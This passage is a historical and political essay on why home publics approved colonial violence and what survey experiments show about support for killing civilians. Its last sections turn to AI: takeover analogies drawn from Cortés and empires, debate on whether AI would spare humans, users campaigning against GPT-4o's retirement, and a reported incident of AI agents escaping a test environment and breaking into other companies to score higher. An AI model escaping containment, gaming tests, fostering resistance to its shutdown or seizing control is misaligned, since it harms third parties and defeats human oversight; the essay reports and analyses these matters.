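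The government's milder policy was still violent. Milner told the Lords that soldiers or police had fired on crowds 37 times during the disturbances, and that he thought the inquiry and the government of India had approved every case except Dyer's. The day after the massacre, aeroplanes bombed rioters at Gujranwala, some fifty miles away, which Churchill left out of his speech. Wagner argues that Churchill could call Amritsar unique only by ignoring how ordinary such violence was in British India. The London Review of Books argues that this goes too far, since critics at home had objected to abuses since Burke's day and had softened British practice. Churchill has the better case on the number killed in one afternoon. But condemning Dyer while approving the 36 other shootings made it much easier for the government to look humane. Dyer's defenders were so occupied with him that they never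 had to ask for more force than the government was already permitting elsewhere.

The two publics also wanted different things. In 1857 newspapers wanted more executions than Canning intended. By July 1920 the shooting was fifteen months in the past. Dyer's supporters approved of what he had done, and they wanted officers to know that in the next crisis the government would stand behind them however many people they killed, as long as they acted honestly. It's hard to say whether they achieved any of this. The rule of minimum force survived. The cabinet took milder action against Dyer than the commander-in-chief had recommended, but it had decided this before the Commons voted, so the 129 votes for Carson's motion can't have been the cause. At most, ministers may have expected trouble from Unionists if they went further.

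The clearest effect was on Indians. Dyer's biographer Nigel Collett, whom the London Review of Books follows, argues that the government's failure to punish the men responsible and the warm support for Dyer in Britain helped turn Gandhi and other Congress leaders from loyal subjects into determined opponents of British rule. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, had collected evidence about the massacre for the Congress inquiry. He wrote that the "cold-blooded approval of the deed" shocked him greatly and showed him how far imperialism had eaten into the souls of the British upper classes.

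## Why these publics approved, and how general the pattern is

The table compares the British and German cases and grades each public's endorsement as acquiescence, approval or pressure for more.

| Case | What the public knew | Grade | What it wanted | Effect on the violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1857–58 | True reports of Cawnpore, with many false stories of rape and mutilation | Pressure for more | Mass executions and Canning's dismissal | None on the first reprisals, perhaps some on later ones |
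| South African War, 1899–1900 | Sieges and defeats, but little about farm burning, which had barely begun | Approval of the war, pressure for more troops | Victory, and silence from opponents | A larger army, with no clear change in its methods |
| Camps for Boers, 1901–02 | Monthly death figures | Mostly acquiescence, with protest from a minority | Among protesters, food, nurses and an end to clearances | Probably fewer deaths, but the clearances went on |
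| Camps for Black Africans, 1901–02 | Almost nothing | Acquiescence at most | Nothing | None |
| Herero and Nama war, 1904–06 | False atrocity stories at first; by 1906, the desert and the camps | Acquiescence and approval | A quick victory | Indirect at most, through what Trotha thought Germans expected |
| German election, 1907 | How the army had fought | Approval by a large minority | Money for the troops, in the name of national honour | Too late for the killing, but more power for settlers afterwards |
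| Amritsar, 1919–20 | Dyer's own account | Approval by a loud minority | Vindication of Dyer | None, because the shooting was over |

Accurate information did not make these publics milder. The British of 1857 believed the most false stories and made the harshest demands, but many Germans in 1907 and many of Dyer's admirers in 1920 approved of killings whose details they knew fairly well. Timing may partly explain why the demands were harsher in 1857. Newspapers took months or years to establish what had happened in the Omaheke or at Amritsar, and by then demanding more killing would have served no purpose.

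Home opinion also had less effect on the killing than Morel or Mill might have expected. Its clearer effects came later, when German deputies gave settlers more power and Indian leaders lost faith in British rule.

### Why people approved

Stories about murdered settlers mattered most in 1857 and 1904 because readers began to follow each conflict with them. A German who first heard of the Herero in January 1904 read that they had killed farmers, and had probably never read about the traders who had been taking Herero cattle, so whatever the army did next looked like a response to the killings. The stories also continued to circulate after they had been corrected, as the letters to the Dyer fund showed.

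True reports from Cawnpore might have had much the same effect without the false stories, though. In the autumn of 2001, after the September attacks on the United States, *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* reports that 88 per cent of Americans approved of their country's military action and 78 per cent wanted action against other countries that supposedly sheltered terrorists. Anger at a real attack was also directed at people who had not carried it out.

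Virtuous violence theory, a psychological theory, helps to explain how decent people came to feel this way. It holds that people who support violence usually think it morally right, because they see it as a way of protecting or regulating relationships that matter to them. Schwartz (2024) uses the theory in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, a study of attitudes to nuclear weapons. It also fits the donors to the Dyer fund, who thought he had saved Englishwomen from the fate of their grandmothers' generation. This is a problem for the restraint hypothesis, which expects conscience at home to oppose self-interest in the colony, because the donors supported Dyer out of conscience.

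Wounded prestige made people want victory more than revenge. This explanation fits the South African War best, because the public pressed for more troops after the defeats of Black Week. In Germany, Bülow treated a disagreement over nine million marks as a capitulation. People who want victory tend to leave the method to the generals, which may be how Germans who never asked for the death of the Herero came to accept it. Prestige explains less about 1920, since the army had suffered no defeat in the Punjab, although Dyer said that the crowd would have laughed at him.

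Colonial war placed a light burden on most people at home, which made acquiescence easy. The fighting in South West Africa cost more than 400 million marks, but that was less than seven marks for each of some 60 million Germans, and most of the soldiers had volunteered. Under the restraint hypothesis, people who gain nothing from a war will be readier to stop it. But people who also lose almost nothing have little reason to think about it, and the German politicians who did object often objected to the expense. The light burden can't be the whole explanation, though, because Britain sent nearly a quarter of a million men to South Africa and half the voters still backed the government that sent them.

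The South African camps come closest to a test of the effect of racial contempt, because the same army set up camps for Boers and for Black Africans, and only the Boer camps became a scandal. The Boers had other advantages, though race had a lot to do with those too. Contempt didn't always lead to approval. Bebel seems to have shared much of the usual German view of Africans but still demanded an end to the war in South West Africa.

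Some people who did not think of Africans as beasts also approved. Grimmer-Solem cites the historian Helmut Walser Smith, who counts left liberals, some of the most progressive people in Germany, among the prominent advocates of near-genocidal violence in South West Africa. Smith argues that they took this position because they had joined their imperialism to a civilising mission. Grimmer-Solem goes further and argues that liberal nationalism was not in decline and gave German imperialism much of its energy and wide appeal. If so, it was a mistake to expect opposition from educated and reform-minded people, and the applause for Dernburg in January 1907 is less surprising.

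Party competition made criticism politically risky in 1900 and 1907, when Chamberlain and the Bülow bloc made their opponents look disloyal. This tactic works only when ministers are waging the war that critics attack. In 1920 the cabinet had condemned Dyer, so Churchill could call the shooting monstrous from the front bench. Campbell-Bannerman, in opposition, had risked his leadership by saying something similar about the camps.

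Electoral systems exaggerated public approval of colonial war in the British election of 1900 and the German election of 1907, but they did not cause it. They also exaggerated the later swings to the Liberals in Britain and the Social Democrats in Germany. Those swings did little to help critics of colonial violence, because by then voters were arguing about tariffs and food.

### Where pressure at home did restrain

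The Boer camps and Morel's campaign against King Leopold's rule in the Congo are the clearest cases in which British opinion improved the treatment of people overseas. Neither reform required a British military defeat, and the reformers had a steady supply of facts, from missionaries in the Congo and from the monthly returns in South Africa.

Germany's critics had none of these advantages in the autumn of 1904. They received no figures from the Omaheke, the men responsible were German soldiers, and letting the Herero return would have meant giving up the total victory Trotha had promised.

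Schwartz's experiments suggest that people's approval of killing depends heavily on the killer's nationality. He ran three in the United States and one in India, describing the same kind of nuclear strike each time but changing the country that launched it. Respondents approved of a strike by an ally or partner about as readily as one by their own government, and found it about as moral. They were less willing to approve when any other country launched it. The same was true of conventional strikes, so the difference had little to do with nuclear weapons. Hypothetical strikes are very different from forced labour, but the finding is close to Rothstein's complaint about British indignation over the Congo.

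There are too few cases of successful pressure to tell which of these conditions are necessary. All of them held in the Congo, and the campaign there still took years.

### Whether democracies kill fewer civilians

The British and German episodes are notorious partly because people at home approved of them, so they can't show how often home publics approve of such violence. Estimating that requires looking at many wars, including those that people at home did not support.

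Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, compared the numbers of civilians that democracies and other states killed in interstate wars between 1900 and 2003. He found little support for earlier researchers' argument that democratic norms lead to fewer civilian deaths. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. They killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, than in other wars, and in wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, or more. He found no sign that democracies had killed fewer civilians in more recent wars.

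Downes takes this as qualified support for explanations based on accountability. Voters can remove a leader who loses a war or wastes their soldiers' lives. When a war drags on, that leader looks for a way to win that loses fewer soldiers, and starving or bombing the enemy's civilians may look like one. The support is qualified because the theory also predicts that democratic leaders will choose easy wars that they can win quickly with few civilian deaths, and his data did not support this prediction. Morel relied on accountability to voters to protect people in the colonies, but it protects them only if voters punish leaders for foreign deaths, and voters mostly punish them for deaths among their own people.

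In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco studied interstate wars over the same hundred years and found that states targeted civilians more when killing them seemed likely to help win the war. A state's type of government did not explain how far it targeted civilians. Neither did ethnic or religious differences between the two sides, or a signature on the Hague or Geneva Conventions, even when both sides were parties to the treaty. They therefore reject Downes's view that democracies are worse, but agree with him that democracies are not reliably better.

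Their result about ethnic difference is probably only weak evidence here against racial contempt as a mechanism, because both studies cover wars between states, which leaves out the war against the Herero and the Indian rebellion. European governments of the time did not think they were fighting states in those wars, and that was part of the contempt. Counting deaths by type of government also doesn't directly measure what the public wanted. Britain and the United States burned German and Japanese cities in the Second World War partly because they had the bombers to do it, and a dictatorship with as many bombers might have done the same.

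### Merom and the publics that recoil

The political scientist Gil Merom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), arguing that democracies "find it extremely difficult to escalate the level of violence and brutality" enough to win (quoted in a review, Arreguín-Toft 2005). He wanted to know why powerful democracies had lost to much weaker opponents, and he studied France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon at length before turning to the Vietnam War.

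A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) breaks Merom's argument into three assumptions: first, that brutality is the cheapest and most effective way to defeat an insurgency; second, that intellectual elites in democracies then mobilise against violence they consider immoral; and third, that the state carries on regardless and uses some of its coercive methods against opponents at home. Presumably that turns still more citizens against the war. Norton (2005), reviewing the book in an American naval journal, stresses that in Merom's account democracies also can't bear their own casualties, especially when the dead come from the educated middle class.

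Merom disputes the objection that the weaker side wins simply because it is more motivated. He asks whether the Algerians or the Lebanese Shiites were more motivated than the Tibetans or the Kurds, who did not win independence. If they weren't, the explanation must lie in the domestic politics of the stronger power. This is a good question, but Tibet and Algeria differed in many other ways, such as how much outside help their fighters could get.

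His thesis offers limited comfort, because a "critical minority", much like Mill's few informed critics, stops the war, and does so late. The war in Algeria lasted from 1954 to 1962, and hundreds of thousands of Algerians died. A similar minority in Germany would have had about four months to stop the killing of the Herero.

Britain won the South African War, although Merom's theory suggests it should have lost. It was a democracy using brutal methods against guerrillas, and an articulate minority protested on moral grounds. One reason it won may be that improving the camps greatly weakened the protest without hampering the army in the field. Merom's theory concerns publics that make victory impossible, and a public satisfied by better camp conditions doesn't do that.

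Conscription may also explain why Frenchmen in the 1950s recoiled from colonial violence and Germans in 1904 did not. France sent conscripts to Algeria, so families of every class had sons there, including families who wrote for newspapers. Germany mostly sent volunteers to South West Africa. On this view Merom and Downes are compatible. A public grows impatient as its own casualties mount. In a small war that it can lose without grave harm, it may demand withdrawal. In a war of attrition between great powers, it can't just leave, and its impatience may lead to the deaths of enemy civilians.

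### Asking Americans about Iran

In a 2015 survey experiment, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a ground war in Iran. One randomly assigned group chose between continuing the invasion, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) reports that 56 per cent preferred the bomb. Another group read that conventional bombs would kill the same number of civilians, and 67 per cent of them preferred the air strike, according to the pair's later summary, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*

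Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that in another version, where the bomb would kill two million Iranians, 60 per cent said they would approve. Approving of a strike is slightly different from preferring it, so the 60 per cent doesn't show that support rose with the death toll. But a toll twenty times as high evidently did not put many people off.

Another result is harder to explain as concern for soldiers. More than 40 per cent of respondents were willing to kill 100,000 Iranians to avoid a settlement that left Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's leader, in place as a spiritual figure. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, interprets this as a desire for vengeance, since the bomb was not needed to end the war. Macaulay described a similar desire in the British public.

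Americans are not unusual in this. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a similar experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most hawkish and the British consistently the least, with the French and Americans in between. In all four countries, a majority or near majority would support using nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. Answers also varied with how highly people valued their compatriots' lives and how inclined they were to want retribution.

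### The argument over the question

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key part of the Iran experiment and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They objected that the original question offered only two choices, to kill civilians or to lose soldiers. When they let people answer in their own words, most rejected both and suggested negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets. According to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, many respondents could not believe that anyone would attack a city, and called it un-American.

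More than 80 per cent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Those who agreed were less likely to approve of the strike, as were people who knew about the Geneva Conventions. Asking respondents to think about law and ethics before the question about the city made them much less willing to bomb it, whatever they knew or believed. According to Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (2019), support would be much lower in a real crisis than in a survey, because human rights groups and generals would be quoting the Geneva Conventions in public.

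That may be so, but in a real crisis some politicians also want people to see only two choices. Bülow dissolved the Reichstag before it could vote on the Centre's compromise, and his allies then asked Germans whether they supported the soldiers or the enemy. Voters in 1907 could have named a third option, as Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents did, and many voted for the party that had proposed it. Making people choose between two options is therefore a poor way to find out what they believe, though it resembles a khaki election fairly well.

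Reminders of law and ethics are just as realistic, as long as somebody is in a position to give them. In 1900 most Liberal leaders were too frightened of looking unpatriotic to do so, but Emily Hobhouse tried in 1901.

Asking people about war crimes can itself make them more accepting of such acts. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020), in *Breaking Bad?*, found that people who had first considered the bombing of an Iranian city were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal. Telling respondents about earlier survey results could also raise support for war crimes. People who learn that most others approve may become readier to approve themselves, and this may have happened in Germany after February 1907, when the middle-class press told readers that the nation had voted for empire.

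### Newer experiments

Researchers have since moved from asking whether people care about foreign civilians to asking when they do. In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021), Dill and Schubiger gave 3,000 Americans descriptions of wars and attacks that varied in several respects. Opinions partly followed the demands of international law, although the study did not mention the law to them. *Kettles of Hawks*, which Dill also co-wrote, found that flat prohibitions had little influence. Both findings can be true, because people can dislike needless killing of civilians and still abandon the rule against killing civilians when they think it is necessary.

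Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, surveyed 1,046 Americans in January 2023, randomly varying the weapon, the number of civilian deaths and the chance of success across a series of possible strikes. Expected deaths influenced support most. This seems at odds with the result about two million Iranians, but respondents who compare many strikes can see that one kills far more people than another. Someone who reads about a single strike has nothing to compare it with, and newspaper readers in 1904 were usually in that position.

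The type of weapon also mattered. Respondents liked cyber attacks best and nuclear weapons least. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they found acceptable, even when a strike with one they found unacceptable would kill fewer people.

Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes six experiments by Roblin, a doctoral researcher, in which support for force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. If people in 1901 and 1906 reasoned the same way, deaths from measles, scurvy and thirst would have troubled them less than shootings, although disease and hunger killed far more people in the camps. Governments had good reason to describe such deaths as accidental results of supply problems.

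In *A Matter of Principle* (2026), Dill, Myers and Schubiger asked whether it matters to Americans that the local population wants an intervention. They dispute the common view that the American public judges wars only by cost and the chance of success. Few of those who debated the 1907 budget asked what the Herero and Nama wanted.

Some evidence also suggests that officials listen to public opinion. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which polling data changed politicians' views on international questions and public resistance made officers warier of recommending force. Publics can therefore restrain governments if they want to, but it is hard to know when they will.

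### Why modern surveys are weak evidence about 1907

None of these experiments can show what German voters thought about the war in South West Africa. The respondents include women, who could not vote in 1907, and all of them grew up after the Geneva Convention of 1949 gave civilians a legal protection that most of them have at least heard of. In the Iranian scenario, respondents weighed the lives of enemy civilians against those of 20,000 American soldiers, but by the election of 1907 the war was nearly over, and a massacre would not have saved many German lives.

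Answering a survey has no consequences, while a vote in 1907 helped decide who would tax bread and govern the schools. Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded, as Carpenter and Montgomery showed, and no one can say which wording comes closest to what a Freiburg Catholic had in mind when he voted for a master baker.

Opinions about the past also change quickly. Days after the atomic bombs fell on Japan in August 1945, Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans approved and 10 per cent disapproved. In 2015, 56 per cent told the Pew Research Center that the bombings had been justified. *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945* reports that only 35 per cent said so in 2025, while 31 per cent said they had not been justified. About a third gave neither answer in 2025, compared with a tenth in 2015, so the pollsters may have made it easier to answer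 "not sure". Even so, it would be rash to use any of these figures to estimate European opinion forty years before 1945.

The change may also be shallower than it looks. In *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, Sagan and Sinclair (2024) asked 2,000 Americans an old question about the bombs, and 36.7 per cent said the United States should not have used any. When reminded that Japan was refusing to surrender, fewer than half of those people stuck to ending the war and leaving the Japanese government in place. By the end of the follow-up, 41.3 per cent of the whole sample had chosen to drop an atomic bomb on at least one city, and 51.25 per cent had chosen to bomb cities by some means. Sagan and Sinclair conclude that the American public may be "more of a goad than a constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons. As in the Iran study, the follow-up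 questions pushed people towards violence by closing off the alternatives.

The old question came from a Roper poll that *Fortune* published in November 1945, and its original results are more useful for thinking about 1857 or 1904 than anything from the past decade. The people who answered had just lived through the war. Fewer than 5 per cent opposed using the bomb at all, and 14 per cent would have dropped one on an unpopulated place first, as a warning. But 22.7 per cent said that the United States should have quickly used many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. That is pressure for more, with a number attached. (When researchers repeated the question in 2015, fewer than 3 per cent gave that answer.)

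Even after nearly four years of war with Japan, and with the president privately calling the enemy a beast, under a quarter of Americans wanted more killing than their government had ordered. If Britain in September 1857 was at all similar, the editors calling for mass hangings had a large minority behind them, and many more readers would have been satisfied with whatever Canning did, provided that he won. The comparison is loose, because most British readers, unlike Americans in 1945, had scarcely thought about the enemy until that summer.

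## What the cases imply for a constituency attached to AI systems

Arguments about AI risk already draw on colonial history, mostly to show how a few hundred men could conquer an empire. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that AI systems would not need overwhelming superiority to seize control from people. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men in 1519 and defeated the Aztec empire, which had several million people, about two years later. Kokotajlo attributes the victory to a modest lead in weapons and a talent for diplomacy, which brought Cortés a huge number of local allies.

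By Kokotajlo's account, the conquests succeeded more or less without support from people in Spain, and Cortés was also disobeying his superiors. The Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army.

*Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on AI systems far more capable than people, uses examples closer to the wars of 1857 and 1904, including the British settlement of Australia, the partition of Africa and the rise of the East India Company. The lesson is again about power, since a much stronger AI could treat humanity as the European states treated Africans.

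Nobody seems to have argued that a public attached to AI systems would either restrain them, as Morel expected the British public to restrain its officials, or urge them on. Any conclusion about such a public is therefore an inference from the history.

The closest argument is in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview. Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, proposes letting AI systems with stable goals earn wages and own property. He thinks they would then want everyone's property to be safe, including that of humans who no longer do any useful work. If the strongest systems wanted to take everything humans own, he argues, weaker systems would object, because they too will be obsolete one day and the same could then be done to them.

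Assadi has to explain why conquerors so often robbed the weak. He answers that total expropriation was rare, and that the Aztec royal family, for example, became Spanish nobles. The Cherokee are a harder case. They had adopted modern farming and an American-style government, but white settlers moved onto their land anyway. President Andrew Jackson then broke the US government's agreements and took the land. Assadi calls this irrational, because it taught tribes further west not to trust the United States, and he thinks the government should have stopped the settlers. When his interviewer, Daniel Filan, said it would have been hard to stop Jackson, Assadi replied that this showed only that the political system was bad or that voters had "bad preferences".

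That is a large exception, since the main problem with home publics is voters with bad preferences. South West Africa is also a difficult case for Assadi. The Herero had treaties with the Germans and had traded with them for years, but the German government still took their land.

### Whether AI systems would spare people unprompted

A restraining constituency would matter less if AI systems cared about people themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this in 2023. Christiano disputed that AI systems would almost certainly care too little to leave anyone alive, but he still thought a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

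He points out that humans give some weight to what weaker creatures want, and he thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on it. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, so it seems odd to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less. Sparing humanity might take less than a millionth of a powerful AI's resources. Developers also train these systems to imitate and please people, which seems at least as likely to produce a little kindness as human evolution was.

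Soares replied that there are many ways of caring about what a weak creature wants, and that most would turn out badly for it. An AI might grant foolish wishes, or reshape people into something it liked better. He doubted that humans themselves had the simple kindness Christiano described, since people who met a young alien species would probably try to teach it their own values. Christiano thought this misread ordinary decency, because people who try to help and find their help unwelcome usually try something else. Soares partly conceded, and came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

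Another participant asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness would not also have a trace of human cruelty, such as pleasure in an enemy's suffering. Christiano said he was arguing only against the claim that AI systems would be indifferent, and had set spite aside.

The colonial cases bear mostly on what Christiano set aside. Home publics had much more than a millionth part of kindness. They paid for missions and for societies to protect native peoples, and some of them sent help to the Boer camps. His argument fits those camps fairly well, because the government granted the easy requests, for tents and nurses, and refused the hard one, to stop the clearances. But a trace of concern protects the weak only if nobody has a strong reason to hurt them, so kindness did little for the sepoys in the autumn of 1857, when people were angry, or for the Herero in the desert, when Trotha wanted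 total victory.

Raymond Arnold, another writer on AI risk, made a different objection in 2025, to people who expect AI to grow more capable gradually and society to muddle through. He granted them, among other things, AI systems that are somewhat nice, defences against the worst ones and special protection for the Earth. He still guessed that most biological humans would be dead or have died out within 10 to 80 years. He argued that because AI systems can copy and modify themselves, some will set out to gather as many resources as they can, even if most are considerate, and their copies will do the same. This does little harm while the solar system has unclaimed matter and energy. Once those run out, the lineages that gather the most will have outgrown the considerate ones and will want the resources that humans hold.

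Arnold illustrated the temptation with the computer game *Factorio*, in which the player builds factories on a planet that already has inhabitants. He tried hard not to harm them, but the only oil he could see lay under one of their colonies. He gave up a great deal to go elsewhere, and came away with some sympathy for empires. He accepted that AI systems might agree among themselves to prevent the outcome he feared, if they did so before the greedy ones had taken over.

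Leutwein's decade of treaties in South West Africa is a better parallel for AI systems than Trotha's campaign, because the Herero lost cattle and land even under Leutwein. Kindness in the first generation of rulers, or of AI systems, would need something to sustain it.

### The argument against relying on supporters

The colonial cases suggest an argument against expecting supporters of AI systems to supply that restraint. The systems, or the companies operating them, depend on investors and customers for money. Engineers can refuse to work or shut a system down, voters can elect a government that regulates it, and almost anyone can damage its reputation. Some of these people are fond of the systems, earn their living from them or believe they deserve protection. When a system harms outsiders, its supporters will tend to hear its side first and take criticism of it as an attack on themselves.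 They will then use their influence to protect it, as British and German voters used theirs to support the army.

Events since 2023 show that users and staff can sometimes change what an AI company does, but it is much less clear whose side they would take.

### Users who defended a model

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from nine days in August. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as something like a friend, and 13 per cent expressed reliance on it for work.

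On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. More people protested this time, but they failed. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the final removal. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent appealed to trust or a continuing relationship and 29 per cent to users' rights. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that its newer models had the warmth people had missed. The company had given way to the earlier protest when doing so was easy, but refused this time once it thought it had met the complaint.

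These users were defending a system that its maker had some reason to distrust. As Wu recounts, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much, and the company later said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Some users went further than asking OpenAI to keep the model, and a petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), called on the company to open-source it. Anyone with enough computing power could then have run it, and OpenAI could not have switched it off.

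Still, the campaign is poor evidence about how people would respond to violence. Nobody asked these users to overlook an attack, and most of what they wrote resembles complaints about other discontinued services. Both studies drew on people who had used the campaign's hashtag, so they can't show how common the attachment was. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort the posts. But the campaign shows that some people will organise to protect an AI system for its own sake, and that a company may listen.

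### Staff who asked for brakes

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, as *Precedents for the unprecedented* recounts, and Altman was back within five days. The employees used their power against the board, whose job was to oversee the company. But they were defending Altman, and presumably their own jobs, so we can infer little from this about their loyalty to an AI system.

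In July 2026 many employees of the leading AI companies asked for restraint. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused the company's model training in response. A week after the disclosure, employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people signed it on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

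The signatories earn their living from AI, and some had built the systems in question. If they were like the colonial home publics, we would expect them to play down the break-ins and resent the critics. Instead, they asked the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

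But the letter was easy to sign. The signatories wanted tools for slowing down and did not commit anyone to using them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so few people can have risked their jobs by signing. More than a thousand signatures probably took longer than a week to collect, so the break-ins can't be the whole reason for the letter. The signatories were also a small minority of the staff at companies as large as Google and Meta.

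In another 2026 letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This letter is closer to the protests against colonial wars, because its signatories objected to what their work might do to other people. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They wanted staff at each company to see that others objected too, whereas the German middle-class press in 1907 told readers that the nation had voted for empire.

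Staff and users may want opposite things. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon signed "Pacing the Frontier". In November 2025 roon had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour was not close enough to what people wanted, and hoped it would die soon. According to Wu, this was one of the remarks that angered the #keep4o campaign.

### Supporters who could be victims

A shopkeeper in Hamburg in 1904 was in no danger from Trotha's troops. In an AI takeover, owners, engineers and devoted users would be among the people losing control of their lives, and perhaps dying. This is the biggest difference from the colonial cases, and it favours restraint. Downes's work on democracies at war suggests that voters punish leaders mostly for deaths among their own people, and in a takeover the dead would be their own people.

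Supporters would have to see the danger in time, though, and some might expect to be spared. The Tlaxcalans, who lived near the Aztec capital and had good reasons to hate the Aztecs, made that mistake when they allied with Cortés. In the final assault on the city in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local warriors, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo imagines a similar outcome with AI, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and then find that the advisers are in charge. Human supporters of AI systems would then resemble the Tlaxcalans more than the public in Spain, and if they too had good reasons for the alliance, it would be hard to talk them out of it.

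The colonial cases apply much more directly where a government uses AI systems against foreigners. People at home are then in the same position as the colonial publics, safe from the violence and reliant on their own side for news of it. They might be even less inclined to object than Germans were in 1904. If Merom is right that democracies give up small wars partly because they can't tolerate their own casualties, sending machines instead of conscripts removes one of the main reasons people turn against a war.

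### When nobody's approval is needed

Trotha could not have fought without the Reichstag's money and the ships that landed his horses. AI systems today depend on people at least as much, for electricity, chips and maintenance, so both supporters and opponents can withhold something the systems need. OpenAI's pause in July shows that a company can still stop its own work.

A system that could run and defend its own data centres would not need human supporters. It would be like Cortés, who destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat and defeated the troops who came to arrest him. Human supporters are likely to have the most influence while AI systems are fairly weak and do limited harm, and less as the possible harm grows. Public approval could still matter a good deal in the earlier period, when governments decide how much control to keep.

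### Other AI systems as a home public

AI systems that took no part in a takeover would be the closest match for a home public. They would be in little danger, might think much as the attackers did, and could get most of their information from the attackers' reports.

Assadi hopes that fear of being next would make such bystanders intervene. Home publics never had this motive, since no Berliner in 1904 expected to be treated as the Herero were, and it might work better than conscience did. But it helps only those who act on it early and together. The Nama did have this fear, and it probably turned Hendrik Witbooi against the Germans, but by then the Herero were already dying in the desert and could not help him.

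Opinions differ on which side AI bystanders would join. A commenter on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* expects systems that partly share human values to form a coalition around humanity, because those values are what they would have in common. Systems with quite different aims might then form a rival coalition. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to cooperate well enough to conquer the world even while competing fiercely, as the conquistadors did while fighting one another.

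Foreign criticism had some effect on Berlin in 1904 and on King Leopold, and Schwartz's respondents judged strikes more harshly when the country responsible was not an ally or partner. If AI systems are at all similar, it would matter a lot whether they saw the attackers as their own side. They might see copies of the same model that way but not a competitor's model, though we can't tell from the behaviour of human publics how an AI system would draw that line.
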